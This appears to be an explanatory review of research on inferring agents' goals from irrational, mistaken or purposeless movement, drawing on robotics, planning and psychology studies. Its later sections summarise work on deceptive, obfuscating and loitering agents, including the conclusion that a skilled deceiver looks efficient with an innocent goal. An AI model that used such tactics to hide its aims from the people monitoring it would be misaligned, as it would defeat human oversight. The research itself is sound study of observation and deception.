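In one test on a simulated arm, the input followed the best path to an object missing from the robot's list. With β fixed at 1, the probability of one of the listed objects quickly approached 1, and a robot that relied on this probability would have taken control from the person and reached for the wrong object. When the robot instead estimated β separately for each listed object, every estimate stayed low, so it left the person in full control. It could then ask for demonstrations and add the new goal to its list.

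Low values for every goal may mean that the user's goal is missing from the robot's list, but a clumsy user heading for a listed object could produce them too. Zurek and colleagues have the robot treat them as a sign of a missing goal. That is a sensible guess when someone is deliberately steering the arm, but not necessarily when the agent is a lost passenger or a broken delivery robot.

### The case for failing cautiously

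An observer may be able to respond well without knowing why her model is failing. The drone never identified the spill, but it kept away from the person because its predictions had become unreliable. Zurek's robot avoided reaching for the wrong object before it had identified the right one. In both cases, doing less was safe, while acting confidently on a wrong inference could have caused harm.

But low confidence in its predictions doesn't always make a robot cautious. In the coffee-spill test, the drone with β fixed at 0.05 had the least confidence, yet it came closer to people than the adaptive drone. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that their drone accepts a route if the chance of collision is below about 1%. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66-metre-square room, the chance that she is in any particular 30-centimetre square is only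 0.7%. The drone's margin for its own flying errors raises this figure, but a forecast spread thinly enough could still make every route look safe.

Lu and colleagues had the opposite problem. With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free space, and the robot became too hesitant. They fixed this by assuming that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. They also report some near misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people and to differences between the model and how people moved.

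A passenger can exploit the airport staff's caution. Masters and Sardina cite evidence that people asked to draw a deceptive path often draw spirals and zigzags. Under the usual approach, this wouldn't hide a passenger's destination for long, because the ranking depends only on where she started and where she is now. But if the staff lower β when she wanders, she can keep them unsure of her gate by continuing to wander. Masters and Sardina suggest treating a sharp drop in confidence as a possible sign of deception, so that a person can take a closer look. The staff would then have a reason to watch her, though they still wouldn't know her gate.

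## Agents who plan badly or believe falsely: inferring goals from mistakes

An observer who lowers β expects the agent to make more mistakes, but no particular kind of mistake. Yet mistakes often follow a pattern. People stop planning too soon, give in to temptation or act on outdated information. An observer who knows the pattern can build it into her rationality model. She then predicts the mistakes an agent with each goal would make, and compares the goals using Bayes' rule as before.

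An observer can infer an agent's goal from its mistakes even when the agent has ruined its chances of reaching that goal. However, she has to assume roughly the right mistake, and the behaviour she sees may fit several mistakes.

### A wasted key

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies agents in a maze with three gems, some keys and some locked doors. Each key works only once. In one case, an agent that wants the blue gem picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze. It then uses its only key on the first door in its way. It needed the other keys as well, and now it can't reach any of the gems.

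Someone watching would probably guess that the agent wanted the blue gem. But an observer who accepts any plan that reaches a goal would have to rule out all three gems, because no plan that starts this way reaches any of them. Assuming noisy rationality over whole plans doesn't help either, because the observer has no completed plan to evaluate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that the agent is boundedly rational, meaning it tries to plan efficiently but has limited capacity to do so. It searches through situations it could reach, favouring those with a low estimated total cost, which is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. After examining a certain number of situations, called its search budget, it stops and heads for the last one it selected. It searches again when it arrives or when something unexpected happens.

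The budget varies at random. In the main tests, the agent has a 5% chance of a lapse after each situation it examines, and it gives up at the second lapse. It examines 38 situations on average, but about one search in ten ends before the tenth situation. The choice of what to examine next is much less random. The probability of choosing a situation is proportional to exp(−estimated total cost / 0.1), so a situation whose estimated total cost is one step lower is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to come next.

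In the maze, the rough estimate counts distance but ignores locked doors. Opening the nearest door brings the agent closer to the blue gem, so it looks like progress. The agent would have to search further ahead to find that opening that door leaves it with too few keys.

### Working back from the failed plan

The observer can't calculate the probability of each goal exactly, because she would have to consider every plan the agent might have had in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with a program that keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and an imagined plan:

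1. Draw a set of hypotheses from the prior. For the failed plan, they used 30 per gem.
2. Each time the real agent moves, move every imagined agent one step too. If its plan covers its current situation, it follows the plan. Otherwise, it draws a new budget and searches further.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of what the observer saw if that hypothesis were true. The program allows for small errors in what she sees, but an imagined agent that is one square out of place loses all but about a 3,000th of its weight.
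4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weakest. Then try revising each one, either by switching to a goal near the agent's current position or by replanning from around the time its imagined path left the real one. Accept or reject the revision at random, with better-fitting revisions more likely to survive.
5. Add up the weights for each goal and rescale them to get its probability.

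The program never has to find a complete plan for every goal, and it searches only when an imagined agent has no planned actions left. In step 4, it can bring back a goal it dropped too early.

In the failed case, the program had not singled out any of the three gems as the agent's goal when the agent picked up the first key. It ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past that gem's door, and it settled on the blue gem when the agent turned towards the first blue door. It still rated the blue gem as the most likely goal after the key was gone.

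Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what an agent wants by calculating how good each action is for each goal. Their version assumed noisy rationality. It favoured the red gem, which took less time to reach, even after the agent had wasted its key. A method based on Ramírez and Geffner's formula had already ruled out the red gem, but after the failure it went back to giving each gem a probability of one third.

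### Accuracy, speed and human judgement

The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the behaviour, and how long it took to compute each step on average. The test set included both optimal and wasteful behaviour. One noisy-rational baseline sampled situations at random to work out the best actions. The other received the test paths in advance, which would be impossible in practice.

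| Task | Bounded planning | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality, paths given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gem maze (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling with blocks (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Computer intrusion (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

The ordinary baseline did no better than guessing in the gem maze and the intrusion task because it couldn't finish its calculations. Its failure there is evidence that it is slow, not that noisy rationality describes the agents badly. With the paths given in advance, noisy rationality was more accurate than bounded planning on all four tasks by this stage. Earlier on, bounded planning did better on every task except computer intrusion. After a quarter of the behaviour, it was right 74% of the time in the gem maze, compared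 with 44%, but only 65% of the time in the intrusion task, compared with 94%. (The times are only roughly comparable, because the researchers ran the methods in different programming languages on different computers.)

The method based on Ramírez and Geffner's formula was also very accurate when agents behaved optimally. In the gem maze, it always ranked the true goal first, while bounded planning did so 73% to 80% of the time. But the formula-based method took up to 30 times as long and couldn't handle irreversible failures.

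The accuracy figures also leave out step 4's revisions, which are slow and hard to tune. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the program needs these revisions to interpret failed plans, so the evidence that it handles such plans comes from a few examples, including the wasted key.

Eight people judged the agent's goal at regular intervals along ten paths, six of them wasteful or failed. The bounded-planning program's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-rationality baseline that was given the paths in advance. On one path, the agent seemed to be going for the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key. People and the bounded-planning program switched to the blue gem. The program assumes that all the noise is in the agent's planning, so the agent would turn back only if it had a new plan. The baseline kept favouring yellow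 because it assumes the agent chooses each action noisily and so might turn back by accident.

### Temptation

An agent can also plan thoroughly and then change its mind. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and each step is a day, someone would prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Researchers also use hyperbolic discounting to explain procrastination.

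In the main example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but turns off to eat at a doughnut shop. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so her route is wasteful whichever food she prefers. This suggests that Alice is "naive", meaning that she doesn't foresee how tempting the doughnuts will be when she gets close.

Suppose the nearer branch is 4 steps from Alice's starting point, the branch on her route is 5 and the café is 7. The café is worth 10 to her, doughnuts are worth 6, and k is 1. At the start, the café counts for 10/8 = 1.25 and the nearer doughnuts for 6/5 = 1.2, so she sets off for the café. When she is one step from the doughnuts and three from the café, the doughnuts count for 6/2 = 3 and the café for 10/4 = 2.5, so she stops for doughnuts. An observer who knows k and the distances can infer that Alice values the café between 1.6 and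 2 times as much as the doughnuts. If she valued it less, she would have gone straight to the nearer branch, and if she valued it more, she would have kept walking.

A "sophisticated" agent called Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. In another example, an agent eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by Beth's route. Evans and colleagues calculated a 59% probability that this agent prefers the café. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, but with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, opinion may have been evenly split.

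These routes could result from ignorance rather than temptation. Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed, and Alice might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the routes in their own words, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences came up more often than temptation. Another 120 people knew that the agent was well informed and had already seen it go to the café twice. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible of the four explanations offered.

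### Hard problems

Noisy rationality also ignores how difficult it is to find a good plan. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star in a maze where the route is easy to find. In a second maze, where the route is just as long but harder to find, it settles for the blue star. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't explain the change, because the rewards and the lengths of the best routes are the same in both mazes.

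Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of planning as a hidden "inference budget" and estimate it together with what the agent values. The observer has to consider every possible budget, but this takes little extra time. A program that searches 20 steps ahead passes through every smaller depth first, so it can produce predictions for all 20 budgets in about the time it needs for the largest.

They tested this on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while the noisy-rationality model showed no significant difference between the agents. The method also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality. That 20% is suspiciously low, since guessing among four directions should be right about a quarter of the time.

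The researchers think the remaining errors came from wrong estimates of how much the agents valued the exits. If so, the method was better at inferring how the agents planned than what they wanted, even though the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed.

Jacob and colleagues also studied people playing chess and a game of describing colours. Their method predicted behaviour at least as well as noisy rationality did, and the estimated budgets were related to players' skill. This is better evidence that the budgets describe something real, but the chess players' goal was already known.

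### False beliefs that make the behaviour sensible

Another approach keeps the assumption that the agent plans well, and looks for false beliefs that would explain what it did. The observer then has to infer goals and beliefs together:

P(goal, beliefs | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs) × P(behaviour | goal, beliefs)

This version treats the agent's goal and beliefs as independent before the agent acts. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a more detailed formula in which beliefs change over time, but simplifies it by assuming the agent knows its environment perfectly.

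*MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about people looking for things at home, shows why false beliefs are hard to distinguish from different goals. If someone is about to open a cupboard that doesn't contain the object she seems to want, she may wrongly believe it is inside, or she may want something else.

In *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting*, Persiani and Hellström describe a computer system that manages a building. It detects someone walking towards a door that, according to its data, is locked. She hasn't fetched the key, so she probably thinks the door is open. Their program looks for combinations of a goal, beliefs and available actions that make the behaviour as efficient as possible. Each combination gets a score of exp(−τ × extra cost), where τ is a constant. Suppose going to the door without the key wastes 12 steps if she knows it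 is locked. With τ set to 1, that explanation scores about 0.000006. If she thinks the door is open, no steps are wasted and the score is 1.

The program draws combinations at random, stores those with high scores and makes similar ones more likely in the next round. In tests on nine kinds of planning problem with four possible goals, it identified the right goal about 93% of the time when given 30% of the actions. It performed poorly on longer sequences unless the researchers gave it workable combinations to start from and reused its results from shorter sequences.

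These tests didn't involve agents with faulty beliefs, because the agent's beliefs matched the original problem. The researchers made the observer uncertain by adding random facts to those beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies a related idea to beliefs about dynamics, meaning what an agent thinks its actions will do.

### When mistakes are more informative than success

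A competent agent may act the same way whatever its goal, in which case an observer can't infer the goal from its behavior. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a driver who wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up her speed. If she plans far enough ahead, she merges between them however much she cares about speed. If she plans only a few steps ahead, she still merges between them when she cares little about speed, but when she cares a lot, she tries to overtake the front car by driving off the road.

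There were four possible levels of concern for speed, so the observer started with a probability of 25% for the right one. If she knew that the driver planned only 3 steps ahead, the typical probability rose to about 50% after she watched the driver. It was 44% for a horizon of 5 steps and still 25% for a horizon of 7. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the researchers' measure of error.)

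They also proved that noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 0 and a positive reward of θ. A perfectly rational agent always takes θ, so the observer can't tell how large θ is. A noisily rational agent takes θ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)). If β is 1, that probability is 73% for a reward of 1 and 95% for a reward of 3, so an observer who sees enough choices can work out θ.

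The researchers compared eight types of irrationality in simulations of small random decision problems. Seven improved inference of the agent's goals at some level of severity, but many made it worse at other levels. The improvements also depended on the observer knowing exactly how the agent was biased.

An observer who mistakes a bias for noise may do worse than one who ignores the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent can collect a nearby reward worth 1 or a distant reward worth either 1 or 4, and the observer considers these two values equally likely. The distant reward is really worth 4, but the agent doesn't look far enough ahead to notice it, so it always takes the nearby one. If the observer knows how far ahead the agent looks, its choices tell her nothing about the distant reward, and she still gives each value a 50% chance.

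If she instead assumes noisy rationality with β at 1 and ignores travel costs, she expects the agent to take the nearby reward half the time if the distant one is worth 1, but only 4.7% of the time if it is worth 4. After seeing the agent take the nearby reward once, she is 91% sure that the distant one is worth 1. After five such choices, she puts the odds at about 130,000 to 1. She is wrong, and further observations make her more confident in the wrong answer because the agent makes the same mistake every time.

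Chan and colleagues found the same problem in their random decision problems and in the driving simulation. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias led to better inferences than assuming noisy rationality, even if the observer misjudged the bias's strength. She could also confuse two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount on later rewards, and still do better. All the people in these experiments were simulated, so it is unclear how well this would work with the mixture of biases real people have.

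### Learning mistakes from examples

An observer may be able to learn an agent's habits without knowing what causes them. Elhadad and colleagues do this by training a separate program for each goal to imitate examples of past behaviour. In the simplest version, each program learns to predict the action the agent took in each situation. When the observer sees a new prefix, she calculates the average squared difference between its actions and each program's predictions, and picks the goal whose program has the smallest difference.

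They tested this on simulated agents with a habit like the woman's of walking to the shop through the park. To reach one goal, the agents went north and then east, although going east first was just as short. To reach the other, they went east and then south. Given 20% to 40% of a route, all three versions of the method always identified the goal. A method that had learned efficient behaviour by trial and error did about as well as guessing. The routes it had learned to both goals mostly started east, so it couldn't use the habit to tell the goals apart.

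For agents without such habits, learning from examples could be a disadvantage. With six possible goals and 10% of an optimal route visible, the simplest version scored 0.37 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the method that had learned efficient behaviour. The most accurate version scored 0.58, but it took about a minute to train for each goal instead of five seconds.

Imitation avoids having to choose a theory of the agent's mistakes, but it needs examples labelled with the agent's goals, and the new behaviour has to resemble those examples. The experiments used artificial habits and kept the environment's rules fixed, so they didn't test whether learning an agent's habits in one environment would help an observer recognise its goals in another.

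### Choosing which mistake to assume

The bounded-planning method tolerates some errors in the observer's assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on paths made by five people, without knowing how those people planned. After three quarters of each path, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time in the spelling task. With simulated agents in the gem maze, its accuracy fell from 73% to 53% when the agents gave up searching much sooner than the observer assumed. Part of this drop may be unavoidable, because agents that give up sooner behave more randomly.

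Different mistakes can lead to different conclusions about the goal, and this is the harder problem. Suppose the hospital nurse decides that the robot plans perfectly but has a faulty map. The corridor route is 20 metres to either room, while the passage route is 24 metres to the pharmacy and 30 to the laboratory. Each of the following errors could explain why the robot took the passage.

| Error in the robot's map | Trips for which it would take the passage | Probability of the pharmacy |
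|---|---|---|
| The corridor is closed | Both | 50% |
| The passage is 6 metres shorter than it really is | Pharmacy only | 100% |
| A door in the passage leads straight to the laboratory, 15 metres from reception | Laboratory only | 0% |

All three maps make the passage the best route to at least one room, so Persiani and Hellström's program would give each explanation a perfect score. If the nurse considers the three errors equally likely, she gives the pharmacy a 50% probability. When she assumed noisy rationality with β at 1, she was 99.7% sure.

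With enough freedom to invent false beliefs, she could make any route look optimal for any destination by adding an imaginary short cut to the robot's map. Her conclusion would then depend on which errors she considered likely before the robot moved. Persiani and Hellström gave each uncertain belief a prior probability of 50% and report finding several rational interpretations of the same behaviour. A more general proof shows that an observer can't separate an agent's errors from its goals by behaviour alone.

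Observers therefore need some other information about the agent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) note in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that methods for modelling an opponent often require prior knowledge of it. Jacob and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by assuming that all the agents in a group value the same things and differ only in how much they plan. Elhadad and colleagues use examples in which the goal is known.

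The nurse could do something similar by watching trips whose destination she already knows. If the robot takes the passage to the pharmacy but the corridor to the laboratory, she can rule out the closed corridor and the imaginary door as explanations. From then on, whenever it enters the passage, she can infer that it is going to the pharmacy. If it takes the passage to both rooms, she can conclude that its map shows the corridor as closed. She will then understand the detour, but she won't be able to use it to tell where the robot is going.

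## People watching movement with no visible purpose

A faulty map can explain a detour only if the robot is trying to get somewhere. People also see movement that doesn't seem to lead anywhere, such as a stranger hopping back and forth on an empty pavement. In the studies of the exaggerating robot arm and the office robot, very odd paths led people to think the robot was pursuing neither of the listed goals, but the researchers didn't find out what people thought it was doing instead. When psychologists have asked this about other kinds of movement, most people have offered an explanation. They may decide that the agent wants to make the movement for its own sake, that it always moves like that, that it is sending a message or that it is hiding something.

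One-year-olds seem to expect agents to move efficiently. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it took a straight path, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them. Other infants had seen the circle jump from the start with no barrier in its way, and they looked about equally long at both. Liu and Spelke (2017) suggest that infants in this situation may stop making predictions about an agent that seems irrational. Or they may just find the jump harder to learn, because no barrier explains its height.

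### When the movement is the goal

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, animated a character called Tim, who jumped, slid to the left, tilted and came back to the middle. He then did the same to the right, and once more to the left. Twenty-six people saw a scene with coloured balls and boxes, in which Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. Another 102 saw the same movements in an empty space.

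All 128 said that Tim's actions were intentional. They then described his intention in their own words. With the balls and boxes present, everyone said that he was sorting balls. In the empty space, 50 of the 102 said that he intended to make the movements themselves, for instance to jump and then slide. Another 33 imagined an external goal, such as reaching for something above him. Smaller numbers thought that he was dancing, exercising or entertaining someone. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

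Schachner and Carey then showed a longer video in which Tim made one more move, and asked whether people had expected it. A move to the right continued the left-right pattern, while a move to the left broke it but put the last ball in the correct box, if there was one. Among people who had named only the movement as the goal, 21 of the 24 who saw him go right had expected it, compared with 4 of the 19 who saw him go left. People who had imagined an external goal in the empty space mostly had not expected the move they saw, with only 3 of 9 expecting the move to the right and 5 of 17 the move to the left. Their explanation of what Tim had done didn't help them predict what he would do next.

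People might describe the movements only because they have nothing better to say. To test this, Schachner and Carey asked another group what Tim was keeping secret. Most said they didn't know or that he had no secret, and nobody named the movements. This is weak evidence, because something Tim does in full view is unlikely to be a secret. The same experiment included a better test, in which some people saw a machine push Tim along the same path while he slept. None of these 30 people named the movements as his intention, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

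In a third experiment, Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. Some people saw him jump only towards the box, while others saw him turn back one or more times.

| Direction of Tim's jumps | Movement as the goal | External goal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Towards, away | 10 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | 13 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
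| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 10 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

These results count against two other explanations. If repetition made people treat movement as the goal, more of them should have done so with each set of jumps. If people treated movement as the goal because Tim had changed nothing, this should have been most common when he ended up where he had started. Neither happened, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out modest differences. People also kept trying to explain Tim's movement by the box. In the four inefficient versions, external goals were more common than movement goals, and some people suggested that Tim was teasing the box or was afraid of it.

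### Why this explanation comes last

Schachner and Carey explain these results using Bayes' rule. Any movement could be someone's goal, so the observer has to divide the prior probability of "the movement is the goal" among a huge number of possible movements, leaving very little for each. An external goal is therefore a better explanation whenever the movement is an efficient way to achieve it. The movement itself becomes the best explanation only when all the external goals fit badly.

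This is almost the same calculation as for M0, the hypothesis that none of the observer's explicit models is right. Suppose the office manager drops M0 and assigns a prior of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the robot wants to follow one particular route for its own sake, divided equally among the 1,000 possible routes. After the coffee detour, she will be 96% sure that the robot wanted to take the route it took. M0 also reached 96%, but under M0 the probability of the same detour the next day is still 1 in 1,000, whereas the detour is certain if the robot wants to follow that route and hasn't changed its mind. Most of the people who named movement as Tim's goal likewise expected him to continue the pattern.

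This explanation is weak because it fits any movement. Every movement is a perfectly efficient way of making that movement, so an observer who used the explanation freely would never find an agent irrational. Only the explanation's low prior prevents this, as a low prior did for the long chains of subgoals that worried Baker and colleagues. The explanation also gives the observer no information about where the agent is going.

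Children may sometimes copy actions exactly because they think the movement itself is the goal. Schachner and Carey describe earlier experiments in which an adult grasped one of her ears. Children grasped the ear on the same side, but often used the other arm. When she grasped the air beside her ear instead, they were more likely to copy the exact movement. If they thought the movement was her goal in the second case, they were copying her goal in both.

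### How wasteful an agent usually is

An observer who knows an agent may not need to infer a new goal to explain its extra movements. *Beyond rationality* (Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) proposes that people judge efficiency against how a particular agent usually moves. In the first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's quirks and discounted them when interpreting its actions. In the second, people explained agents' behaviour in their own words, and whether they attributed a goal to a superfluous movement depended on how efficient the agent was by its own standards rather than on the path's objective efficiency.

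Discounting a quirk can preserve information that an observer would lose by lowering β. After the office robot's detour, Masters and Sardina's formula left the observer 89% sure of coffee. If she knows that this robot wastes 14 units on every errand, she can subtract them before applying the formula. The extra costs for coffee and mail then fall from 14 and 20 to 0 and 6, so β stays at 1 and she is 99.8% sure of coffee.

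The subtraction is safe only if the agent wastes the same amount whatever its goal. If the hospital robot takes the service passage only on trips to the pharmacy, a nurse who discounted this quirk would lose her best clue to its destination. She also has no baseline the first time she sees the robot.

### Movement as a message

A person waving moves a hand back and forth without changing anything around them. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that people recognise such movements as messages because the movements quickly show that the agent isn't trying to change anything physical. The researchers call a movement rare if people would be unlikely to make it while pursuing a physical goal. Zigzagging towards a door is inefficient but not rare in this sense, because people sometimes reach doors that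 way. Repeating a movement without changing anything is one way of making it rare.

In their first study, people watched a dot that represented an anthropologist walking around an island. She was either doing jobs there or communicating with a helicopter overhead. Participants rated how likely she was to be communicating on a scale from 1 to 7. Royka and colleagues measured the rarity of each path as

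rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end / distance travelled)

The correlation between rarity and the ratings was 0.80, and 0.87 in a repeat of the study. The fraction in the formula equals Masters and Sardina's rationality measure if the end of the path is the goal. So participants were more sure there was a message when they saw wasted movement, which would make Masters and Sardina's observer less sure of a goal.

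The formula measures ordinary inefficiency, however, so this study couldn't show that rarity was what mattered. Royka and colleagues therefore also calculated how well each path fitted all the places the anthropologist might have been heading for:

P(physical goal | path) ∝ P(physical goal) × sum over places of [P(path | place) × P(place | physical goal)]

The lower this probability, the more communicative the path should look. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.77, no better than for the simpler measure. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers left out two of the eight types of path. Of these two, people found paths that retraced themselves to the start more communicative than the model predicted, and paths that wandered in one general direction less so. Royka and colleagues suggest that a message has to be quickly recognizable as one. This would explain both differences, but the researchers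 had picked out these two types because the model fitted them worst.

A stronger result came from adding lakes to the island. The paths were the same, but now the anthropologist seemed to be walking round the water, and the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99. People were evidently considering why she might have walked that way, not just reacting to the shape of the path.

Participants might still have chosen "communicating" only because they could think of no other explanation. Royka and colleagues tested this by asking other people to explain the same paths without mentioning communication and rate how hard that was. They report no significant relationship between difficulty and rarity. But when they repeated the test, the correlation was 0.38 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.83). The interval excludes zero, so difficulty may explain part of the effect.

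The researchers had also told participants that the anthropologist would be communicating in about half of the videos. In later, less direct studies, they filmed a woman making ordinary hand movements, such as wiping her hands, and repeating altered versions in a place where they would achieve nothing. Some participants judged whether anyone else was in the room. People in the United States thought so in 95% of trials with the altered movements, and the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, in 79%. For the ordinary movements, both populations usually thought she was alone. These figures exclude people who gave the same answer every time, including 26 of the 85 Tsimane' participants.

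### Planning around an observer

In these studies, people inferred that someone was sending a message without learning what it was. A robot arm that swings wide of a cup sends a more specific message, because the swing shows which object the arm is reaching for. In both cases, the agent makes an effort to change what someone else believes.

Ho and colleagues model this kind of behaviour as planning. Their *Supplementary Materials for “Communication in Action”* begin with ordinary goals, such as cycling to work with as little pedalling as possible. An agent giving a demonstration also plans how its actions will affect the observer's beliefs. An observer who takes this second aim into account can again see behaviour that was legible but inexplicable as rational.

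Take the hospital robot again. With β at 1, a nurse who expects only efficiency will be 99.7% sure of the pharmacy if it takes the 24-metre passage, and about 50% sure if it takes the 20-metre corridor. Now suppose that the robot knows this and wants her to understand where it is going. It would walk 10 extra metres to take her from no confidence in its true destination to complete confidence. Its score for a route is then:

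score = 10 × (nurse's probability for the true destination) − length of the route

For a robot going to the pharmacy, the passage scores about −14.0 and the corridor −15.0, so the longer route is now the better plan. For a robot going to the laboratory, the passage scores −30.0 and the corridor −15.0.

A more sophisticated nurse could take this into account. If the robot chooses between these scores with β at 1, she will expect it to take the passage on 73% of its trips to the pharmacy, whereas the first nurse expected 1.8%, so she can now explain the detour. She can also learn from seeing the robot stay in the corridor. A robot that wanted to show that it was going to the pharmacy would probably have avoided the corridor, so she will be 79% sure that this one is going to the laboratory.

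This explanation requires her to assume more about the robot. It must know that she is watching, or the whole explanation is wrong, and it must care what she thinks. It must also have a model of her, which in this example is of a nurse who doesn't suspect it of communicating. If the robot expects her to look for signals, she has to work out how it would plan for that as well. The 10 metres are also a guess, and she could explain almost any detour that revealed the goal, however long, by supposing that the robot cared more about being understood.

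*Guiding Inference* (Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) studies how people signal their intentions through efficient actions. An agent with two equally short routes to its goal could signal that goal by taking the route that leads away from the other possible goals. An observer who looked for signals only in wasted effort would miss this.

### Loitering near a scanner

An agent that knows it is being watched may also want to mislead the observer. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) define suspicion as uncertainty about an agent's motives combined with a risk of harm. They showed 30 people animations of robots and vehicles in a hospital, a warehouse and a delivery network. In the hospital, robots could go to charging points or to MRI scanners, which were dangerous for them to touch. The researchers told participants that the robots knew they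 were being watched and that some might have been manipulated into sabotage.

Participants could press a button to mark an agent as suspicious, and then another to stop it. Some agents went directly to a safe or dangerous goal. The others behaved in one of three ways:

- **Loitering:** the agent went directly to the area around a dangerous goal, then moved about at random before completing its task.
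- **Obfuscation:** it kept a dangerous goal and a safe one about equally likely for as long as possible.
- **Deception:** it went halfway to a dangerous goal, headed purposefully for an arbitrary spot, then turned back towards the goal and repeated the process.

For loitering, the researchers defined "near" a goal as within the distance at which the cost-based formula always makes that goal the most likely one. If two rooms are each 20 metres from the start and 12 metres apart, this distance is 6 metres. The formula therefore always makes the dangerous goal a loiterer's most likely destination, even while the loiterer moves randomly.

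| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Average steps before this | Average further actions before people stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 2.5 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 23.9 | 2.6 |
| Deception | 88% | 30.2 | 4.4 |

Masters and colleagues conclude that loitering was the most suspicious behaviour, because people stayed suspicious for longest before stopping the agent. But people marked loiterers as suspicious slightly less often than agents that went straight to a dangerous goal. The longer delay may be partly due to the plans, since a loitering agent takes longer to reveal its intentions. No agent loitered near a safe goal, so the results show that aimless movement near something dangerous keeps people undecided, but not that aimlessness arouses suspicion by itself.

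The deceptive agents went furthest before anyone suspected them. Their detours were often wasteful, but each looked purposeful while it lasted. Magicians also rely on actions that look purposeful. Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) explain in *Extended Goal Recognition* that a trick combines a method, which the magician hides, with an effect, which the audience is supposed to believe. A magician can make the method less suspicious by giving it an innocent reason, called a ruse. For example, taking something out of a pocket can hide the act of putting something in.

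According to *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection*, spectators always wonder why a magician did something, and a ruse gives them a false answer. *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* reports that theorists of magic advise performers to avoid superfluous movements, because unjustified ones arouse suspicion. A skilled deceiver should therefore look like an efficient agent with an innocent goal. The spirals and zigzags that people tend to draw as deceptive paths would suggest clumsy concealment at best.

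### Telling the explanations apart

The explanation people chose depended heavily on the setting. Tim hopped around with no obvious audience, and many people thought he just wanted to hop. The anthropologist had a helicopter above her, and people interpreted her wandering as a message. The hospital robots were potential saboteurs. None of these experiments offered people all four explanations on equal terms, so they can't show which one an observer would choose in a neutral setting. They also measured people's beliefs, which may be wrong. Tim, for example, was a cartoon with no real goal to discover.

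An observer who could watch the same agent in different situations would have better evidence.

| Explanation | If the agent thinks it is alone | If it knows someone is watching | If it has a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to make the movement | The movement continues | The movement continues | The movement may disappear |
| It has a quirk | The movement continues | The movement continues | The same quirk appears |
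| It is sending a message | The movement stops | The movement makes its goal or message clearer | The movement changes to suit the new message |
| It is hiding something | It goes directly to its goal | The movement makes its goal harder to infer | The movement stops if there is nothing to hide |

These are tendencies, since a dancer may perform only for an audience and a cautious thief may assume there is always a camera. There is some evidence that people use the presence of an audience in this way. Royka and colleagues report another study in which people saw odd movements as the goal in themselves when neither a physical goal nor a message was plausible. When an observer was present, people again explained the movements as communication.

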